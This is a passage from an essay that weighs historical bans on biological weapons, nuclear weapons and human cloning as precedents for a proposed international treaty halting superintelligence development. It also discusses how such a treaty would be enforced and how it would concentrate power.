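| Biological weapons (treaty of 1972) | Only by purpose, since vaccine makers use the same germs | Barely | Moderately | Yes, to some militaries | The Soviet Union cheated for about two decades |
| Nuclear weapons (treaty of 1968) | Yes | Mostly | Very | Very | Nine states have them |
| Human reproductive cloning (national laws, mostly since 1997) | Yes | A birth, but not an attempt | Modestly | Hardly | No confirmed case |
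| Superintelligence | With difficulty | Large training runs, for now | Very, but less each year | Very | – |

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then expanded its programme, hiding much of it behind a civilian pharmaceutical organisation called Biopreparat. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned the scale of the programme only when a senior scientist defected in 1989. Boris Yeltsin admitted to the programme in 1992.

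The American Enterprise Institute cites the Soviet Union's violation of the Biological Weapons Convention as an argument against an AI pause. The case shows that signing a treaty does little to restrain a government that badly wants what it has renounced. But the convention had no inspectors, so the case is weaker evidence against a treaty that has them. It is stronger evidence against MIRI's proposed use of interviews and whistleblower programmes, which may work in California but fail in a police state. Biopreparat and its partners employed tens of thousands of people, and for over a decade none of them gave the West a full account.

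Nuclear weapons are a more encouraging precedent. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have them by the 1970s. Nine countries have them today, and 191 states have joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and North Korea left. Enriching uranium takes special equipment and leaves traces, and inspectors can look for both. They still missed Iraq's secret programme before the 1991 Gulf War, and governments gave them wider powers afterwards.

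This record counts against the claim that worldwide enforcement needs a body with unchecked power. The International Atomic Energy Agency has a few hundred inspectors and no army, and it can only report a violator to the UN Security Council. The violence has come from individual states. The United States invaded Iraq in 2003 over banned weapons that did not exist, although inspectors had found no sign of a revived nuclear programme. Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in 2025. A ban on superintelligence could lead to similar attacks on data centres, whose purpose would be harder to establish from outside.

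Human cloning shows how easily a ban can hold when hardly anyone wants the product. Dozens of countries outlawed cloning babies after scientists announced in 1997 that they had cloned Dolly the sheep. The United Nations adopted only a non-binding declaration, and the United States still has no federal ban. Scientists in China cloned monkeys in 2018 by the same basic method used for Dolly, yet nobody is known to have cloned a person. Doing so would endanger the child and bring the scientist disgrace and little profit. Superintelligence might make its owner the richest and most powerful person in history, so cloning is very weak evidence of how well a ban on superintelligence would hold.

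MIRI writes that such precedents show a mechanism is feasible but do not guarantee it will work. Three cases cannot establish how often prohibitions succeed, and a prohibition can appear successful because nobody discovered the violations. The standard for success also differs. Four countries acquired nuclear weapons outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and most people still think the treaty is worthwhile. If MIRI is right about the danger, one uncontrolled superintelligence would be a complete failure, although a ban that held for 20 years first would have allowed a good deal of time for research.

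AI technology also changes faster than nuclear technology. Centrifuges made uranium enrichment much easier to hide than it had been in the enormous plants of the 1940s, but that change took decades. If AI efficiency tripled every year, AI development would become similarly hard for inspectors to detect much sooner.

### Power with and without a ban

MIRI's treaty would give the main powers to an Executive Council, with the United States and China as its first members. Every other country would depend on two governments, one of them a one-party state, for permission to do large-scale computing. MIRI admits that officials could abuse the central control of AI infrastructure, the monitoring of training runs and the tracking of researchers. It suggests narrow powers, oversight by several countries and openness about what inspectors do. These safeguards would help in democracies but would do little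 for a Chinese researcher, whose government already watches dissidents and would be given a reason by the treaty to watch scientists too.

MIRI argues that power would be more concentrated without a ban, because perhaps one to ten people would control the first superintelligence. That number is a guess. If the several companies now close together at the frontier stayed close, their owners might check one another. Rendall and colleagues warn that a state with a decisive lead could replace the rivalry between nations with a hierarchy that it leads, though they also cite analysts who think spies would soon erase any such lead. Ball told Wiblin that he also worries about the imbalance of power if AI companies become worth $50 trillion, which is more than the United States produces in a year.

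The two kinds of power differ in how easily others could take them away. During a halt, the inspectors would have no superintelligence. Governments could cut their budget, refuse them entry or leave the treaty, as North Korea left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. If someone owned a working superintelligence and could control it, others might be unable to take that power away. A body that only inspects is therefore the smaller threat, though its surveillance would be a real loss of freedom.

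This changes if the same body also runs the only project allowed to build superintelligence, as in the fourth step of Ball's argument. It would then have the powers of both inspector and owner. Governments could reduce the danger by keeping the inspectors separate from the project and giving several countries the means to shut it down. They could also decide that nobody should build the system at all, but the ban would then have to be permanent.

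Opponents who think superintelligence is far off, or that many companies will build it together, can argue without contradicting themselves that enforcement would concentrate power more than the technology would. Those who also claim that whoever wins the AI race wins overall have a harder time making this argument. If they are right, an unrestricted race would give its winner more power than any inspector has ever had.
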